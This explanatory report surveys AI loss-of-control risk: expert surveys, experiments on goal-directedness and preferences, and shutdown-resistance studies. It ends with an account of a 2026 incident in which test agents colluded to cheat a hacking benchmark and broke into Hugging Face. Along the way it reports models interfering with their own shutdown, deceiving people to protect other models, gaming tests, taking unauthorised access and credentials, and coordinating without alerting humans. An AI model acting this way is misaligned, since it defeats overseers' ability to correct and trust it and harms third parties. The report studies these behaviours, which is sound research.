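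Gradual loss of control doesn't require any AI to seek power or disobey anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes it as unintentional and as the work of many agents. Many of the jobs that AI takes over would require limited agency, but building AI without agency would not rule out loss of control. If every minister and judge had a purely predictive system like Bengio's Scientist AI, and those who ignored its forecasts did worse and lost their posts, then after some years ministers and judges would hardly be making the decisions they signed.

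People may also lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people lose control whenever AI severely enough disrupts something they depend on, even if the AI controls nothing itself. For example, a city would lose control of its food supply if several companies' software made deliveries so erratic that the city could no longer feed itself. The paper adds that control comes in degrees and differs from one group to another, and that AI far below superintelligence can reduce it.

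The strongest reason to doubt gradual disempowerment is that people would notice it. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that it is much harder to see why humans would fail to contain a problem caused by AI that doesn't seek power, since such AI would not try to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may notice and still be unable to coordinate, because a country, company or voter loses a lot by holding out alone.

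Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this reply too mechanical. The gradual scenarios are full of feedback that makes matters worse, such as profits that buy political influence, but include almost none that counteracts it. Societies have rarely accepted great changes so quietly. Jedlička expects mobilisation and serious conflict, perhaps before the most capable systems exist, because people act on what they believe is coming. The expectation of superhuman AI could itself cause a political upheaval, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

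That people might resist is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. Strikes work because employers need workers, and people would be losing that leverage. They would have the most power to resist at the beginning, when the economy was booming and they seemed to have the least reason to. Whether resistance succeeds therefore depends largely on whether people become alarmed while they are still needed.

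### Handing over on purpose

People might also give up control deliberately. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that the heads of AI companies began arguing publicly about this possibility in November 2026. The case for handing over control starts with self-driving cars. If statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would lead to more deaths.

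Mills associates this view with Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions say some employees go further and think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. A spokesperson answered that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

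Other executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people should have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who expects it thinks it would be good.

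The driving example is weak evidence that society would hand itself over to AI. If self-driving cars became dangerous next year, people could start driving again, as long as the cars still had steering wheels and people still knew how to drive. A society that handed decisions to AI would lose control only if it also gave up the power to take those decisions back, or forgot how to manage without AI.

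If people freely chose to hand power to AI, that would not be a takeover, because it would not be against humanity's will. Carlsmith also allows that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, provided that people choose it knowingly. But a few companies or governments could make that choice for everyone else. And an AI that did want power might find it easiest to persuade people to hand it over. If it were persuasive enough, observers might be unable to tell this from a free choice, which would make active loss of control hard to distinguish from passive loss of control.

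### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers covered almost exactly the situation in which AI outperforms humans at every task. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In autumn 2023 they asked respondents to assume that this would happen one day and to divide 100 per cent among possible long-run outcomes for humanity.

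The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9 per cent. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 38 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, and one in ten respondents gave it at least a 25 per cent chance. Most of these researchers therefore didn't think catastrophe follows from machines being better at everything, though many considered it a serious possibility. The question covered every cause, so the 5 per cent includes misuse by people but might exclude a takeover that left people fairly comfortable.

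The survey also asked about extinction directly, giving each respondent one of three versions of the question:

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

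Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from an inability to control AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely, because it is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Respondents probably rated it higher because a specific cause is easier to imagine. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

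In a question more closely related to propensity, Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each one. The median respondent considered only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less likely than not. By contrast, 82 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

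Answers like these are good evidence of what researchers believe, but much weaker evidence of what will happen. Respondents to the same survey gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, and of being able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. They also thought it would take about 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

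### Newer surveys

AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another wave of the same survey in 2024, with results "coming soon". Other groups have asked different questions.

The most recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 97 from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 from industry. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

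The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if progress by 2030 is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, which is again roughly the case in question. On this estimate, as on Carlsmith's, great capability raises the risk considerably, but a good outcome remains much more likely.

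The 10 per cent is not an estimate of takeover, because it includes catastrophes that people might cause with AI, such as terrorists making a deadly virus, and excludes any takeover in which nobody is killed. The panel also considered smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the median expert thought that AI would more likely than not cause one by 2050. Forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and faults in critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI that seeks power.

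The odds depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. The study counted more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which helps explain why its result sounds far more alarming than LEAP's. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, by the figures Carlsmith uses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that five of the risks stayed above 10 per cent even with practical countermeasures in place. They included unemployment and the concentration of power, which fit passive loss of control better than a revolt by machines.

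Who answers matters just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a version of the 2023 extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. The wording also differed slightly, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

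Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe from AI, from under 0.01 per cent for LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these people mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, which covers anything going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, including through the actions of people and governments.

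### Why experts disagree

Two studies looked at why people give the odds they do. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Their opinions fell into two loose clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that we could turn it off if it misbehaved, and that others overstated the risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge by themselves.

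The clusters make it look as if the argument is mainly about agency. The average answers of different professions suggest otherwise. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
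| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |

Safety researchers and academics differed only a little on whether AI would have goals or drives, but much more on whether people could switch it off. Only about ten safety researchers took part, so this is only weak evidence.

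Field also found that 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the people who knew least about such ideas worried least. Field takes this as a reason to explain the ideas better. That may help, but people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it, so their doubts could also explain why they know less. Someone who thinks AI will only ever be a tool could still have reason to worry, because gradual disempowerment could happen with tools.

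For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group, made up of experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, put it at 0.12 per cent.

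According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither group changed its view much after hearing the other's arguments, which suggests that the disagreement wasn't simply due to one side missing some facts. They differed over what the longer-term future of AI would be like, and over who has to prove their case. The arguments for takeover will look weak to anyone who expects strong evidence from people predicting an unprecedented disaster, while the reassurances will look just as weak to anyone who thinks that people building machines more capable than humans must first show they can control them. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and neither side had a comparable record on events that have never happened.

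## Experiments on whether models pursue goals

Researchers can't yet experiment on a system that outperforms humans at every task, but they can test whether more capable existing models also try harder, whether larger models have more consistent preferences, and what models do when somebody wants to switch them off. If goals came automatically with capability, they should become easier to detect as models improve.

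### Measuring effort separately from skill

A model that fails at a task may lack the skill, or may have it and not use it. Most tests record only the result, so they can't distinguish the two. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separated them by estimating how well each model could do and comparing that with how well it did.

The tests take place in a simulated world of building blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are typically off by several per cent. In one task, it has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. In another, it has to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also has to build those towers, while some of its moves go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it.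 The last task combines all of these.

Each task breaks down into smaller jobs, such as estimating the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues gave the models these jobs on their own and recorded their errors. They then simulated how well a model with those errors would do on the whole task if it used its skill fully. The score is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skill − random result)

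Each result is an average over many attempts. A model that uses all its relevant skill scores 1, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0.

Here is an invented example. With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. Suppose a model measures well enough, when measuring is its only job, to reach 16.8 on average, but its towers average only 16.2:

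(16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67

A less skilled model that could build a tower of at most 16.2, and did, would score 1 because it used its full ability. The more skilled model built an equally tall tower but could have built a taller one.

In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to score slightly below 1 on the tasks that involved measuring, although the gap was small enough to be chance. Most of the others fell further short. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once.

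GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to given specifications. When they also had to work out which towers to build, they did no better than the other models, so they received lower scores for goal-directedness. Across the eight models, a model's skill poorly predicted how much of that skill it would use.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order mostly held in another test, where a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap.

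These results support the separability claim in one respect, because they show that a model can be capable of a task without fully trying to do it. They don't show that the models had no aims of their own, because Everitt and colleagues tested only how hard models worked towards the goal in the prompt. A model that takes too few measurements may have learned in training to keep its answers short, which is a modest competing aim. Two of the newest models tested also had the highest scores, and developers who want better agents could train for higher ones.

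*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests capability first, because an agent that keeps failing may be unable to succeed. The agent handled intermediate goals well, along with changes to its surroundings that made the task no harder. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, and so did irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

### Whether preferences become consistent

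It is harder to tell whether a model has preferences that nobody put in the prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences using von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of consistent choice. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property.

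A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and chose the values that best fitted the model's answers:

P(model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. The model chooses each outcome half the time when the utilities are equal, and chooses the one with the higher utility about 84 per cent of the time when the gap equals their combined spread, which is the square root term.

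One can describe any behaviour as maximising something, as Shah's example of the twitching robot illustrates. This test is more demanding, because a single set of utilities must also predict choices that the researchers did not use to fit it. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and circular preferences like Ann's were rarer. A model that answered by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, whereas the largest models had them in less than 1 per cent.

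The preferences also carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but they were also more averse to AI gaining power by coercion. Models moderately liked power without coercion, but this preference did not grow with model size.

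This is some of the best experimental evidence against the separability claim, because nobody set out to give the models these preferences, and the preferences became more orderly as models became more capable. But a model gives up nothing by choosing between two sentences. A person can consistently prefer world peace to a new kettle and still put effort only into getting the kettle. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

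Critics have asked whether the preferences hold when the questions are worded differently. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) finds that asking about moral preferences in several ways reveals inconsistencies that a single phrasing would hide. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes earlier experiments with similar results, including some on moral dilemmas. However, Mazeika and colleagues had found that the preferences held up when they rephrased the questions or translated them into other languages.

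In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the models' task rather than the wording. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes while working on a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts (1 would mean identical rankings).

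The finer details were much less stable. On average, about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied. For a typical pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In a related test of how Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, changing the job made a significant difference in 37 per cent of cases, while changing the wording did so in 10 per cent.

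Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts. An aim that changes with the type of document would be a poor basis for a takeover. However, Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted to read. If only the guess changed, the model could still have stable preferences.

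*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested newer models in another way. Someone who would choose a treatment that eases a disease over a free holiday should also choose a cure for that disease over the holiday. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ranked from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each rung and 30 other statements. For each pairing of a ladder with a statement, a model passed if it never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one.

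Across 16 models and settings, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. Reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem in writing before it answers, made a large difference to the GPT-5.4 models:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

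The full GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller Mini, so Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that consistency simply grows with scale. The models did understand the ladders, since they preferred the higher of two rungs about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly.

The pass rate understates how consistent the models were, because one reversal anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model that independently got each of the six steps right 92 per cent of the time would pass only about 61 per cent of the time (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). Ajayi and colleagues also found that a curve with no reversals fitted most of the models' choices closely. But a model that ignored the rungs completely would pass, because its choices would never fall. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from rung to rung on average, which may explain part of its high score.

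The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Large models seem to have a rough ranking of good and bad outcomes, but the details depend on the job and on what they are comparing. Mazeika and colleagues' 23 models covered a wide range of ability, so consistency might rise with ability at first and then level off. None of these experiments tested whether the ranking guides what a model does over weeks of work, which is what would matter in a takeover.

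### Random mistakes and systematic ones

An AI pursuing the wrong goal would go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models' mistakes look like that. They gave models the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

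error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance. If a model answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half, its error is 8, split equally between bias and variance, so its error-incoherence is 50 per cent. Hägele and colleagues used a related measure for multiple-choice questions.

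Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This is partly because hard problems take longer, but the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, even though both were about equally successful. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced the randomness in most cases, but this effect was much smaller.

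Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained their own models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means that their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

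Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, a takeover that requires a long, coherent plan is less likely, because the models were least coherent on long tasks.

One reason for caution about this conclusion is that random errors don't rule out a stable aim. A poor darts player can aim at the bullseye every time and still scatter darts all over the board. Error-incoherence is also only the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes far more reliable at reaching its target. If a model's bias² fell from 20 to 2 and its variance fell from 20 to 8, its error-incoherence would rise from 50 to 80 per cent while its total error fell from 40 to 10.

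Random errors can also be corrected. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They point out that an agent in the real world often can't undo an action and try again, but it can check a plan several times before acting. Agents also could not have progressed to increasingly long tasks if their errors had accumulated without correction.

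The most important limit of these experiments is that Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would remain as models improve and eventually cause most of the error. The results therefore don't address Yudkowsky and Soares's main worry, which is about that kind of mismatch, as in the examples of squirrels and flatterers.

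### Models that resisted being switched off

Some experiments have looked for instrumental convergence directly. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials despite explicit instructions not to. The rates differed greatly between models and depended on how clear the instruction was. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

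Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that models resisted shutdown less often as the instructions became clearer. At first, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in between 88 and 95 per cent of trials. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the user added that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent only when the user said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

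These results could mean that the models wanted to survive, or that their instructions conflicted and didn't make clear which came first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports the second explanation. The company's researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they made it clear that shutdown came first, the model complied in all 1,000 trials. It still complied every time when they told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the same clarification, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every trial.

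All three models also complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the task, as LeCun expected of the coffee robot. Their earlier resistance fits Russell's side of that argument, because an unfinished task was enough to make them resist, and they showed no sign of a separate wish to survive.

One reader of the Google DeepMind report argued that this is the logic of instrumental convergence, even if a clear instruction can override it. Developers can't write an exception for every harmful action that might help with some task. The reader also expected this logic to influence models more as they train on longer tasks.

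A member of the team replied that resisting shutdown because of one particular task is different from having a general tendency to preserve oneself. The narrower explanation fully accounted for the experiment's result, so the experiment was no longer evidence for the general tendency, though it didn't rule it out. The reader thought no separate tendency was necessary, since a more capable system would apply the same reasoning in many more situations.

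The researchers agree about what the models did but not about what more capable ones would do. The narrow motive could still be dangerous in an agent with a task that lasts for years. However, the models generally obeyed a clear instruction, which Russell's robot would not have done. Google DeepMind's researchers see the behaviour more as an accident risk than as a sign of misalignment, though they accept that it is hard to write instructions that cover everything an agent might encounter.

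Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of a puzzle. A model may behave differently when it treats the threat as real, so both Gemini's resistance and its perfect compliance are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a real shutdown.

Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Schlatter and colleagues' work. The models faced only one kind of task, nothing serious depended on it, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve are evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the experiment as proof of a survival drive, but one resistant model out of 13 would still be a problem if millions of people used it.

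Some other results are harder to explain as confusion about a task. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which models defied their instructions in order to protect *other* AI models, including by deceiving people and disabling shutdown. Drexler's mimicry channel is one possible explanation, since human writing has many characters who break rules for their friends. Fortune also described Anthropic's tests of 16 models from several developers, in which some models acted against their fictional employers despite explicit instructions not to. When Anthropic published those results in 2025, it had not seen such behaviour in actual use.

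### How good the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of this kind. They looked at eight properties that feature in accounts of how AI might escape human control, and assessed each study for three kinds of validity:

- construct validity: whether the test measures what it claims to measure, such as deception and not the repetition of memorised text;
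- content validity: whether it covers the whole of the property or only part of it;
- external validity: whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Three of the authors independently rated each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and the majority decided. If any rating was insufficient, they called the study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were doubtful, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the evidence pointed. A study needed a majority of reasonable ratings to earn "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". They then combined the studies of each property. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all:

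| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training or a test awards points) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an aim that matches the intended one only in training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
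| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about its own situation) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |

These labels grade the strength of the evidence, not how likely each danger is. A danger could be quite likely and still be labelled only weakly plausible if every test of it was artificial. Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight judgements into a probability of losing control, because nobody knows how the properties interact.

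In the studies of agency, models completed programming and other technical tasks by themselves. Uuk and colleagues accept this as evidence of agency in narrow areas, but none of the studies tested whether it extends to very different and more dangerous work. Both studies of self-preservation used artificial crises that made the threat to the model obvious. In one of them, self-preservation became much rarer when the researchers left out explicit information about the threat. The models may have been playing a role or following instructions, and neither study tested for less obvious forms of self-preservation, such as gathering resources long before any threat appeared.

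Only one study received a "highly" rating, and it was evidence against situational awareness. The overall judgement on situational awareness is also the most sensitive to the scoring, and more generous ratings could have changed it from weakly implausible to weakly plausible.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results because null results attract less attention. Even so, no property was rated higher than "weakly plausible". This is a reason to hesitate before treating a dramatic experiment as proof that models have dangerous goals.

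However, the models in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues warn that weak evidence about them does not limit what more capable models might do. The judgement on agency is probably the most outdated, because agents now take on much longer tasks. Trhlik and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues tested models from 2026, but they asked the models to choose between statements and did not observe whether they pursued goals over a long period.

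None of the 19 studies had high external validity. Better experiments could raise it for some properties, but probably not for the most dangerous ones, because no responsible researcher would run a model without containment to see whether it tried to escape. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from what models do in ordinary use.

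## What AI systems have done in use and in company testing

By autumn 2026 AI had surpassed people most clearly in mathematics, so its proofs are a natural place to look for signs that superhuman ability gives an AI aims of its own. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he found it "working with Claude". The proof is more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge also released millions of lines of code that verify it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

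Claude was working towards a goal that people had chosen, whatever share of the proof it found alone. Mathematicians had wanted a proof for more than 150 years, and Alpöge describes the hypothesis as a "principal guiding light". Alpöge presents the proof as joint work.

Harrison Dupré notes that in September OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the motion of fluids. A dispute over credit followed, but mathematicians had posed that problem too, long before any model worked on it.

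In a thought experiment in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the Solar System into computers to do so. Nothing in Alpöge's announcement suggests that Claude tried to do anything except prove the hypothesis. This supports the separability claim better than a chess engine does, because Claude has learned a great deal about data centres, AI companies and what happens to old models.

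It is still weak evidence about motives. Claude had a project with a definite end and enough computing power to reach it, so seizing more would have gained it little. Lean also checks only the proof, not what else the model did while working.

### How far models are from "every task"

Superhuman skill at proofs doesn't guarantee skill at everything else. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried had solved. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to put first. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. However, METR would need more hard tasks to find the limits of the model's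 abilities, which these tasks did not show.

Nobody has yet observed a system that outperforms humans at every task. The weaknesses METR saw were largely in judgement about what matters. Any long independent project, including an attempt to take power, needs that judgement. The conduct of current models is therefore only limited evidence of what a system with better judgement would do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

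In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models spent days attacking Hugging Face, although no person had asked them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident for METR. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

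OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board.

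Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI was not using such a check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents joined projects to deceive the scorer they expected. Some sought private data on Hugging Face that would reveal how it worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which reached private database records and code repositories.

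Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many had more than one reason:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
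| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

Learning how a test is scored is a much narrower aim than power, because it concerns one result and loses its point when the test is over. The agent that organised much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no connection to the programs in the test. Nor did the agents put their own survival first. Several volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and one received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". (Many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their chances of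 passing, so they thought they had little to lose.)

But the agents did seek power as a means to other goals. Two thirds of those in the table sought infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour even for agents with narrow goals. The agents also took access that nobody had given them, so a developer can't assume that a system will be limited to the access it starts with.

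In general, the agents can't have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Unclear instructions explained much of the resistance in the shutdown experiments, but here one agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it," and carried on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

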